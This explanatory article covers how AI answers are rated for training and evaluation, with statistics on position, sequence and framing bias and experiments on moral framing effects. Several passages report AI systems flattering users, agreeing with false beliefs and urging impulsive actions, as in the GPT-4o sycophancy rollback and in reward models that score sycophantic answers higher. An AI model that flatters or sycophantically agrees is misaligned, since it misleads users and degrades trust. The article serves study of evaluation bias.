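# Rating AI answers so that order and framing do not decide the result

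## How AI answers are rated, and how order and wording sway the raters

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. Developers use ratings of the models' answers to compare models and to train new ones. Most often, a rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. The rater may be a person or another language model, which researchers call an AI judge. The order of the answers, the wording of the question, and who seems to have written an answer can sway both kinds of rater, though none of these has anything to do with quality.

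An AI has produced two answers to a question from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with bringing people into existence: "Is it wrong to create a person whose life will be barely worth living?" The confident answer is a flat "no" in polished prose, on the grounds that such a life is still good for the person who lives it, so creating it wrongs nobody. The hedged answer starts with an admission of doubt, followed by the objection that the same reasoning would favour a huge population of barely tolerable lives over a small, flourishing one. It then distinguishes adding an extra person from having a worse-off child when a better-off one was possible, and ends with a tentative "sometimes". In this example, the hedged answer is better argued, and a good rating procedure should show that, but a rater in a hurry may well miss it.

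### From a rating to a trained model

The standard way of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect raters' choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high numbers. RLHF is now only one stage of training, alongside training on tasks with checkable answers. AI judges also do much of the rating, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more and an AI judge's costs less than a cent.

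The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace back to a statistics paper of 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

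Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These scores don't measure truth because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

If raters pick confident answers over equally good hedged ones 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score confident answers about 0.4 points higher. The last step of training can then amplify this preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from a known result that idealised training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ measures how hard the developers push for reward. Suppose the model began by giving confident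 and hedged answers equally often, and the two differ in nothing else that affects the score. It ends up confident 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$, matching the raters' choices, and 88% of the time with $\beta = 5$.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a false answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The team then generated many new responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more responses to choose from, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and decreased on the others.

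On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. Users who click are raters too, and they reward what pleases them at that moment. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

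A bias in the reward can also spread well beyond where it began. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before the company found the cause. This bias may not have come from human raters, but one that did would also reach the model through the reward.

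### Position, sequence and framing

An order effect is any change in a judgment caused by the order in which the rater sees the material. Within a single comparison, the order effect is position bias, a tendency to choose whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. For example, a rater who favors the first answer picks the confident answer about barely worthwhile lives when it is on the left, and the hedged one when the two are swapped.

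Order can sway people without their knowing it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one mentioned position, and people explained their choices by differences that did not exist. AI judges' verdicts can also change with order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a test in which four AI judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries, once in each order. With ties ruled out, swapping the order changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict on about half the pairs without favouring either position, so establishing a bias also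 requires checking whether the changed verdicts mostly favour the same position.

Position bias in AI judges is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Errors on these close pairs can be especially harmful when the ratings are used to train reward models. Wu trained reward models on data with 30% of the labels reversed. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the pairs with the clearest winners left it largely intact.

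In a sequence effect, an earlier item changes the rating of a later one. For instance, a rater may give the hedged answer a higher mark after a run of sloppy answers than after a run of excellent ones. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator who was scoring texts for subjectivity reported that several highly subjective texts in a row made the next ones seem more objective. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) provides stronger evidence from an experiment with five items. Raters gave scores that were closer together at the start of a sequence and further apart towards the end, so the two worst items scored higher when they came early. The researchers suggest that people hold back extreme marks until they have seen more of the items.

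Order also sways AI judges, though the evidence is harder to interpret. In *AMEL* (2026), a judge answered 21 yes-or-no items in one conversation, with its earlier answers still in view. When the clear "yes" items came first and the clear "no" items last, its rate of "no" rose from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth item. Some of that rise was expected, since the later items were more clearly "no". When the two kinds of item were interleaved, the drift disappeared, but the judge still leaned towards "no" overall.

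A framing effect is a change in judgment between two descriptions that are meant to convey the same facts. For example, a rater might choose the more confident of two answers both when asked which is more helpful and when asked which is less helpful. In the textbook medical example, people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate. Expertise does not reliably protect against order or framing effects, since professional philosophers show both.

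Raters also tend to favour assertiveness over factual accuracy, according to a finding cited by Kaufmann and colleagues, because accuracy is hard to judge without outside help. Reward models show a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers and changed nothing else. The accuracy of five reward models in picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five scored the unhedged one higher. The hedged answer about barely worthwhile lives would therefore be at a disadvantage whatever the merits of its argument.

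### Errors that averaging removes, and errors that it leaves

An obvious response is to ask more raters, and whether that helps depends on the kind of error. Write the score that rater $i$ gives to an answer as

$$x_i = m + b + e_i$$

where $m$ is the answer's real merit, $b$ is a bias that all the raters share, and $e_i$ is that rater's own random error, as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, averaging over $n$ raters divides the typical size of the random part by $\sqrt{n}$. A hundred raters shrink it tenfold. They leave $b$ exactly where it was. If everyone gives confident prose an extra point out of ten, the average of a million raters contains that extra point, and looks very precise.

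In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out three conditions that must hold for disagreement between raters to be mostly random error: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they hold stable views about it, and the rating task captures those views without distortion. Many everyday comparisons plausibly meet these conditions, especially where one answer is clearly better. Questions about values often do not, because people who have never thought about the matter form a judgment on the spot from whatever the wording and layout bring to mind.

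Comparing raters with one another does not reveal the biases they share. It can show that one rater likes long answers more than another does, but not whether both like them too much. *BA-DPO* (2026) states that preference data fix the biases "only up to a common offset".

Asking raters to check their own choices does not help much either. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses. On some trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice the switch in 91% of 200 such trials. A fluent justification is therefore poor evidence of a considered choice, though the result does not prove that the first choices were arbitrary, since raters could no longer see the two responses side by side.

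Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have high noise and low bias, while AI ratings have low noise and high bias. If so, adding human raters should help more than adding copies of one AI judge. But human bias is low only by comparison, and Lambert warns that human raters can favor flattering or long answers and be swayed by an answer's opening words.

Reliability is how consistently the same material gets the same rating, and validity is how well the rating measures what it is meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person's ratings may be highly reliable but still fail to measure what the researchers wanted to know.

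A remedy can likewise make ratings more consistent but do little for their validity. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), AI judges picked a score from a list of five, and a score's position in the list affected how often they picked it. Balancing the order of the list removed this effect by design. It brought the scores detectably closer to human scores in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias, and the other four comparisons were inconclusive.

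### Five remedies, and why philosophy is the hard case

The main remedies target different problems. Counterbalancing, or showing the same material in each possible order equally often, is aimed at position bias and sequence effects. Rating the same answers under several wordings of the question or instructions is aimed at framing effects. Blinding hides who or what wrote an answer, and as far as possible its style, so that reputation and polish don't raise its score. Scoring the reasoning separately from the conclusion, usually with a rubric (a written list of criteria, each with its own score), is meant to stop raters from giving higher scores to whatever they already believe. Calibration tasks, which have known answers, help identify unreliable raters to retrain or discount, and can also expose a bias that all the raters share.

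That last ability depends on having an answer to compare with. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that bias is difficult to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward, and they recommend a reference set of pre-labelled cases. Such a set is easy to get in mathematics. If a rater keeps preferring confident proofs, someone can detect the bias by checking the proofs and finding the false ones.

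The question about barely worthwhile lives has no answer key. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call questions of this sort conceptual, meaning that there is no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, yet people can make progress by debating arguments. Raters who prefer the confident answer might therefore be biased, or they might be judging soundly that the hedging adds nothing, and we can't use a known correct answer to determine which. Cooper and colleagues assume that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Two philosophers who disagree about whether it is wrong to create a person with a barely worthwhile life may still agree that the objection about huge populations is serious and that the confident answer doesn't reply to it.

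## What swapping the order corrects and what it leaves: the statistics

Position bias is the easiest of these problems to correct, because two answers can appear in only two orders. Statisticians developed many of the formulas long before chatbots existed, for taste tests, where people may favour whichever food they taste first, and for sports leagues, where teams tend to win more often at home.

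### A term for first place

A position term adds one number to the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model. In the comparison between the hedged and the confident answer about barely worthwhile lives, $d$ is the hedged answer's lead in quality, as the raters see it, and $g$ is the advantage of being shown first. If the hedged answer comes first, it wins with probability $\sigma(d+g)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If it comes second, the confident answer gets the advantage, so the hedged answer wins with probability $\sigma(d-g)$. A negative $g$ means that raters favour the answer they read last.

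Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this model to Davidson and Beaver, who proposed it in 1977 in a slightly different form. Each item $i$ has a worth $\pi_i$, and when A comes first it beats B with probability

$$\frac{\gamma \pi_A}{\gamma \pi_A + \pi_B}$$

This is the same formula, with $d = \log \pi_A - \log \pi_B$ and $g = \log \gamma$. Being shown first therefore multiplies an answer's odds of winning (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) by $\gamma$. A pull of $g = 1$ multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the first of two equally good answers wins 73% of the time. With $g = 3$, the factor is 20 and the first answer wins 95% of the time.

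Ratings in both orders make it possible to separate quality from position. Let $p_1$ be the hedged answer's win rate when it comes first, and $p_2$ its win rate when it comes second. Then

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = d + g \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = d - g$$

The average of the two log-odds is $d$, and half their difference is $g$. If the hedged answer wins 82% of the time when shown first and 38% when shown second, the log-odds are about 1.5 and −0.5, which gives $d = 0.5$ and $g = 1$.

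This calculation can fail when there are only a few ratings. If all five raters who see the hedged answer first choose it, the log-odds are infinite, which is the kind of failure Butler and Whelan's paper is about. Analysts therefore usually estimate one $g$ for each rater, or one for everybody, from many pairs at once. Standard software does this, and *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes one free package, BradleyTerry2, with an optional order effect.

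Not every pair has to appear in both orders. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works out which sets of comparisons are enough to separate $g$ from quality. Comparing three answers with one another is enough, even if each pair appears in only one order. If A comes before B, B before C, and C before A, the three quality differences cancel, so the log-odds of the first answer winning add up to $3g$. This method assumes that all three answers lie on a single scale of quality, which showing a pair in both orders doesn't require. That assumption is less safe for philosophical arguments than for chess players.

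### What a position habit costs

Suppose the hedged answer's lead is $d = 0.5$. Many evaluators swap the answers and then average the two win rates, rather than the log-odds. The table shows what they would find if half the ratings came from each order. Its last row gives the number of ratings needed for the hedged answer's expected lead over 50% to rule out a tie at the usual 5% level.

| | $g = 0$ | $g = 1$ | $g = 3$ |
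|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer wins when first | 62% | 82% | 97% |
| Hedged answer wins when second | 62% | 38% | 8% |
| Average of the two win rates | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Ratings needed | about 60 | about 78 | about 350 |

The last row comes from

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(\bar{p} - 0.5)^2}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average win rate. These are bare minimums. A study of exactly this size would detect the lead only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many ratings: 120, 160 and 710.

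Counterbalancing removes the tilt, so two equally good answers would each come out at 50%, however strong the pull. But at $g = 3$ almost every verdict depends on little besides which answer came first, and swapping the order cannot recover the missing information. Estimating $d$ from the log-odds gives the right size for the lead but doesn't reduce the number of ratings needed to distinguish it from zero, which is about 84 at $g = 1$ and 380 at $g = 3$.

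If a philosopher takes 15 minutes to make a careful comparison, rating a single pair of answers 78 times takes about 20 hours, and rating it 350 times takes nearly 90. Lowering the pull from 3 to 1 would reduce the ratings needed from 350 to 78, saving more than three-quarters of the work.

The figures also assume that the analyst uses the order of the answers in each rating. If a coin flip decides the order each time and nobody records the result, position adds noise, and the minimum rises to about 97 ratings at $g = 1$ and 1,770 at $g = 3$.

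*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for the shrinkage. Let $D$ be the share of first-place choices minus the share of second-place choices when a rater compares equally good answers. For answers close in quality, averaging the win rates multiplies the lead in log-odds by about $1 - D^2$. At $g = 3$, $D$ is about 0.9 and the factor is about 0.18, so a true lead of 0.5 appears as 0.09.

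The rule fits real verdicts well. Liu and colleagues used one set of questions to estimate how answer position affected each AI judge's verdicts. On other questions, they measured how strongly quality affected each judge's verdicts, with and without a position term. For the 15 judges where the comparison was possible, the ratio of the two measurements closely followed the predicted factor, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

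Accounting for position matters when dropping the worst judges, because a judge that strongly favors one position can look as if it can't tell good answers from bad ones. In one dataset, the model Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for responsiveness to quality, but 15th once the analysis included position. In another, the chatbot claude-v1 ranked first when the analysis left out position, but GPT-4 ranked first when position was included, which matched the human vote.

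Cai and colleagues point out that averaged win rates also no longer fit a single scale of quality. For example, if three answers are each one point better than the next and the pull is $g = 3$, the averages convert back to log-odds gaps of 0.20 between neighbours and 0.54 between the best and the worst. On a single scale, the gap between the best and the worst would be 0.40, the sum of the two neighbouring gaps. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model is therefore the wrong model for such averages, even when the design is perfectly balanced.

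### Ways to arrange the swap

Giving each rater a random order is the simplest design. Each rater reads the pair once and the assignment needs no planning, but the two orders balance reliably only when there are many raters. With ten raters, coin flips produce a split of 7–3 or more uneven about a third of the time. At $g = 1$, a 7–3 split would give one of two equally good answers an expected win rate of 59%.

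Showing each order to five raters avoids this without adding any reading. The two groups of raters must be alike, which random assignment ensures on average. Liu and colleagues stress that the orders must be balanced within each judge and each pair, not just in total. Suppose half the raters have a pull of 3 and always see the confident answer first, while the other half have no position habit and always see the hedged answer first. Each order occurs equally often, but if the answers are equally good, the confident one wins 73% of the ratings. The design also can't show whether a particular rater's verdict on a pair would have changed if the order had been swapped.

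Showing both orders to the same rater does show that, but it doubles the reading. A human rater who remembers the pair may repeat the earlier verdict just to be consistent, so this design needs a delay, preferably with other pairs in between, and it assumes the delay is long enough for the rater to forget. AI judges need no delay, since a new conversation can leave out everything from the old one.

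A rater's two verdicts on the same pair are not independent. If 39 people each rate a pair twice and their two verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the 78 ratings carry about as much information as 52 independent ones. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) sets out the standard analysis, which assumes independent judgments, while *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes models that allow for dependence when the same raters compare every pair. Ignoring this dependence makes results look too certain. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, where several judges rated the same responses to each prompt, treating all verdicts as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true win rate only about 83% of the time.

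Some evaluators go further and keep only the verdicts that survive the swap. This has an appealing property. If a rater's two verdicts are independent, given $d$ and $g$, the odds that a surviving verdict favours the hedged answer are

$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)} = e^{(d+g)+(d-g)} = e^{2d}$$

Among surviving verdicts, the pull of first place cancels out completely. With $d = 0.5$, the hedged answer wins 73% of them whether $g$ is 0, 1 or 3. But 73% overstates its lead, since raters with no position habit would choose it in 62% of single ratings. The share of double ratings that survive falls from 53% at $g = 0$ to 42% at $g = 1$ and 10% at $g = 3$.

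For a single pair, the analyst can correct the exaggeration by halving the log-odds. With many pairs the problem is worse, because the filter discards close cases more often than easy ones. At $g = 1$, it keeps 39% of verdicts on two equally good answers and 71% of verdicts on pairs with a lead of 2. In philosophy the close cases are often the ones worth asking about, and a reward model trained on the remaining verdicts would have few examples of fine distinctions.

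Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, avoid this loss by counting a changed verdict as a tie, so every pair stays in the data. But a tie gives each answer half a win, which is the same as averaging the two win rates, so the lead shrinks as in the table.

### Measuring consistency, and what difficulty does to it

Shi and colleagues use three measures of a judge's behavior. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the same answer wins in both orders. Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to 1, for a judge that always picks the second, with 0 for no overall preference for either position. Repetition stability is the share of a judge's verdicts that match its most common one when it sees the same pair in the same order several times.

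Position consistency alone is easy to misread, since it is only 53% at $d = 0.5$ even with no position habit. Repeating a comparison in the same order helps distinguish noise from the effect of position. At $g = 1$, two verdicts disagree 38% of the time on average when the order is the same and 58% when it is swapped, so the swap adds 20 points. In Shi and colleagues' tests, capable AI judges generally had a repetition stability above 0.85, so chance could not explain most of their changed verdicts.

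Verdicts change more often on close pairs even when the pull of first place is the same for every pair, because a small lead is easier to overturn. With a constant pull of 1, verdicts are consistent 39% of the time when the answers are equal and 71% of the time when one leads by 2. A larger number of changed verdicts on close pairs therefore doesn't show that the pull is stronger there.

The pull of order may still vary between comparisons. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) lets the advantage of playing white in chess depend on the two players' average strength, on the theory that strong players make better use of it. The evidence for this from 11,802 decisive games was weak, though the advantage may rise slightly among the strongest players. For AI answers, the pull could plausibly be larger when the arguments are hard to follow,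 because a tired or confused rater is less able to judge the content.

The choice of design matters more if position bias varies between pairs. When each pair appears in both orders, averaging its two log-odds gives its quality difference $d$, whatever its position bias $g$. When each pair appears in only one order, the analyst has to subtract a common $g$ estimated from all the pairs. Suppose this estimate is 1 but the true $g$ for difficult pairs is 2. Subtracting the estimate leaves a bias of 1 in the log-odds, so when two difficult answers are equally good, the one shown first is still favoured 73% to 27%.

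Averaged win rates can also make equal leads look unequal when the pulls differ. For example, an easy pair and a difficult pair might both have a lead of 0.5, but with a pull of 1 for the easy pair and 3 for the difficult one. The averages would be 60% and 52%, and a reader would take the difficult pair for a near tie.

### A preference hidden by a position habit

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested whether language models favour machine-written text. They had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, or two abstracts of the same scientific paper, one written by a person and one by a language model. They presented each pair in both orders. The models mostly chose the machine-written version, but some also strongly tended to choose whichever item came first.

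Laurito and colleagues warned that swapping the order doesn't undo a model's bias toward one position. In their example, a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. Averaged over both orders, the machine-written text wins only 58% of the time.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed data from a later version of the experiment, in which five models both wrote descriptions and chose between them. In the 27 runs with records of how often the model chose the first text, the rate ranged from 11% to 92%, so some models strongly favoured the second text. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items, meaning that the model chose the same place in both orders. Removing those items changed the machine-written share by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42 points in the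 most extreme run.

The clearest case is Llama 3.1 70B choosing between human-written and machine-written product descriptions. Position decided its choice in 72% of the items when the machine-written text was its own, and in 26% when another model had written it. Llama chose its own text over the human text in 63% of all valid trials, but in 83% of the items where order made no difference. In the raw figures, it chose the machine-written text almost 20 points less often when that text was its own, but this gap disappeared among the items where order made no difference.

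The 83% is probably too high as an estimate of what Llama would do without position bias, because it comes only from verdicts that favored the same text in both orders. If the position-term model held with the same $d$ for every product, the corresponding figure would be about 69%. This figure is rough because some products surely had clearer winners than others, but it supports Żatuchin's advice to record the position in every trial and model its effect instead of deleting the affected items. Over the whole dataset, Żatuchin found that the models shared a strong preference for machine-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

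### Balancing a sequence of items

Raters usually judge several pairs in one sitting, so the sequence of pairs can also affect their ratings. Four pairs have 24 possible sequences. If the two answers within each pair can also appear in either order, there are 384 possible versions of the session, far too many to use them all.

A Latin square reduces the number of sequences needed. Every item occupies every place exactly once across the set, so four pairs need only four sequences. Shi and colleagues use this idea when a judge picks the best of three answers. They show three of the six possible orders: 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Each answer appears once in each place, but answer 2 comes directly after answer 1 in two of the orders, while the reverse never happens.

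That matters if there is carry-over, a sequence effect from one item to the next. Four items allow a better arrangement:

| Group of raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Every item still appears in every position once, and it directly follows every other item once. If an excellent pair of answers makes the next pair look worse, the effect falls equally on all the other pairs. Tournament organisers face a similar problem, and *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997) reviews schedules that balance home and away games and even out carry-over effects between rounds.

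To balance position within the pairs too, the organiser makes a second version of each sequence with the answers in every pair swapped. That gives eight lists. With ten raters per list, each pair gets 80 ratings, just above the minimum of 78 for $d = 0.5$ and $g = 1$.

The arrangement assumes that carry-over comes only from the item immediately before. It doesn't balance longer-lasting effects, such as a standard that a rater forms over the first three items and applies to the fourth. Like the swap within a pair, it spreads carry-over evenly but doesn't remove it, so the ratings remain noisier than they would be without it. For AI judges, a simpler solution is to start a new conversation for every pair.

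### Adding framings

The same method extends to the wording of the instructions. Suppose some raters answer "Which answer is better argued?" and others answer "Which answer has the more serious flaws?", with the choice reversed in the second case. Two orders and two framings make four cells. If $f$ is the amount by which the first wording favours the hedged answer relative to the average of the two wordings, the log-odds that raters judge the hedged answer better are:

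| | Hedged answer first | Hedged answer second |
|---|---|---|
| "Which answer is better argued?" | $d + g + f$ | $d - g + f$ |
| "Which answer has the more serious flaws?" | $d + g - f$ | $d - g - f$ |

The average over all four cells is $d$. Comparing the columns gives $g$, and comparing the rows gives $f$. The four cells also show whether the bias toward the first answer is stronger under one wording than under the other. If it is, the table needs one more term.

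Adding a second wording doesn't necessarily require more ratings. Eighty ratings split across two orders and two wordings give 20 per cell, and the average over the cells is about as precise as before if the framing effect is modest. A separate verdict for each wording, with the same precision, takes 160 ratings. In the four-pair session, the eight lists become sixteen, with five raters on each, and every rater sees only one wording. Each further feature with two versions doubles the number of cells. *Optimal design of factorial paired comparison experiments* (Goos and Grossmann, 2011) describes how to construct efficient designs for comparisons that involve several attributes, including when order within the pair matters.

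A balanced design uses both possible orders of two answers, but nobody can list every reasonable way to word an instruction, so an average over framings depends on which wordings someone chose. Suppose the hedged answer's log-odds, averaged over both orders, are 0.9 under one wording and 0.1 under another. The average is 0.5, a clear lead. Adding a third wording with log-odds of −0.7 would lower the average to 0.1, close to a tie. Unless there is a reason to prefer one set of wordings, neither average is a better measure of the answer's real lead. It therefore makes sense to choose the wordings before collecting ratings and to publish the result for each wording alongside the average.

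An evaluator who tests only one wording of a prompt can't tell whether the wording affects the result. Laurito and colleagues used one prompt for each selection task, and Żatuchin lists the single prompt among the limits of the reanalysis. The preference for machine-written text might be weaker or stronger under other instructions.

An evaluator can test the effects of instruction wording and answer order by changing them while the answers stay the same, but an answer's length or polish normally stays with it in every comparison. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that if each answer has its own unknown quality, no number of comparisons can separate that quality from a judge's preference for such a fixed feature. Separating them becomes possible when the same content appears in two versions, such as one terse and one elaborate. Rewording the instructions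 works on the same principle, but it reveals only how the chosen wordings differ. If all of them favour the confident answer, that bias stays in $d$, together with any error that all the raters share.

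## Experiments on removing order and framing effects from moral judgments

A balanced design spreads the effects of order and wording evenly over the answers, but it leaves each rater as easily swayed as before. Raters who resist these effects would be more useful, because their verdicts would depend more on the answers themselves. Psychologists and philosophers have looked for ways to get such raters, mostly using moral dilemmas. They have told people to reflect, recruited experts, required people to give reasons, and given the same person a problem in two wordings. Reflection and expertise made little difference. Giving people both wordings changed many responses, though not clearly for the better.

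### The disease case and the size of the effect

Much of this research goes back to a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Officials expect a disease to kill 600 people and must choose between two programmes. In one wording, the cautious programme will save 200 people, while the risky one has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other wording, 400 people will die under the cautious programme, while the risky one has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The outcomes are the same in both wordings, but 72% of people chose the cautious programme when the options were described in lives saved, and only 22% when they were described in deaths, according to *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021).

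McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 published experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which the wording of a moral problem stressed either its good outcomes or its bad ones. They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. When each participant saw only one wording, $d$ was 0.50. If a yes-or-no question divides people evenly overall, that means roughly 60% answer "yes" under one wording and 40% under the other.

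The published record probably overstates the effect, because small studies that found little effect seem to be missing. McDonald and colleagues used a statistical rule to estimate 93 missing results, which lowered $d$ to 0.22, or about 54% against 46%. That figure is also uncertain, because nobody has seen the missing results. The effect varied widely between experiments. Tversky and Kahneman's original percentages correspond to a $d$ of about 1.2, more than twice the average of 0.55 for published experiments that used their problem unchanged. Students and non-students showed effects of similar size.

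### Philosophers with time to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral dilemmas swayed philosophers about as much as it swayed other people, even though many professional philosophers discuss such cases for a living. Their 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave reflection and expertise a better chance to reduce these effects. It compared 497 respondents with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

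All participants began with two versions of the trolley problem, a family of cases about killing one person to save five. Everyone saw Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. Half also saw Push, in which someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. The other half saw Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path, so the killing involves no physical contact. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

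They then read about two disasters modelled on the disease case, an epidemic and a nuclear meltdown, and chose between a cautious programme and a gamble in each. One text gave the number of people who would "be saved" and the other gave the number who would "die". The texts appeared in random order.

Half the participants were in a reflection condition, where they were told to weigh arguments for and against their first reaction and to consider how they would respond to other variants of the case or other ways of describing it. After each case, they had to wait 15 seconds before the question appeared. Their median time for the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 in the ordinary condition.

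Neither expertise in philosophy nor reflection detectably reduced the framing effect. In the first disaster case, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were given as deaths and 32% when they were given as lives saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%. The effect was no smaller in the reflection condition.

Order mattered in the trolley cases too. The table shows how many people gave both acts the same rating. It leaves out the 2% or so who rated Switch worse than Push or Drop.

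| | Switch shown first | Switch shown second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors who specialise in ethics (either pair) | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers (either pair) | 42% | 52% |

Reflection changed people's judgments. In the reflection condition, 39% of participants rated the two acts alike, compared with 54% in the ordinary condition. But the effect of order didn't shrink detectably. An evaluator who told raters to think harder might see their verdicts change and conclude that the instruction had removed a bias, even if the verdicts still depended on order just as much.

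Philosophers who said they already knew the material, had held a stable opinion about it or had expertise in it were not detectably less swayed than other philosophers either. For the trolley problem and a related moral principle, 77% reported familiarity, 40% a stable opinion and 20% expertise. For framing effects, the figures were 62%, 26% and 13%. Ethics specialists showed a larger order effect, but the difference could easily be due to chance, particularly among so many comparisons. The study was large enough to detect a fairly small difference between philosophers and non-philosophers, but its comparisons among philosophers were less sensitive and could have missed a modest benefit of specialised expertise.

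The instruction in the reflection condition was easy to ignore, because participants did not have to write down another description of the case and nobody checked whether they had thought of one. A philosopher who works on a problem for months, and answers critics who describe it differently, may do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that a high enough level of expertise helps, though they haven't found evidence of such a level. They doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote a classic paper on the trolley problem, would change her verdicts with the order of the cases.

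In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann report a more mixed result from an online experiment that tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Participants rated a claim that he should make the noise, worded to end with either the swimmers "being saved" or the fisherman "being killed". This difference in wording significantly affected laypeople's ratings but not philosophers'. Wording modeled on the disease case affected both groups.

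Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers have an advantage with some frames, but that nobody can tell which ones without testing. The evidence for this advantage is thin, since the difference between the groups across all five scenarios was not statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledged that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects. Still, an evaluator who plans to rely on expert raters would benefit from testing them on the wordings they will see.

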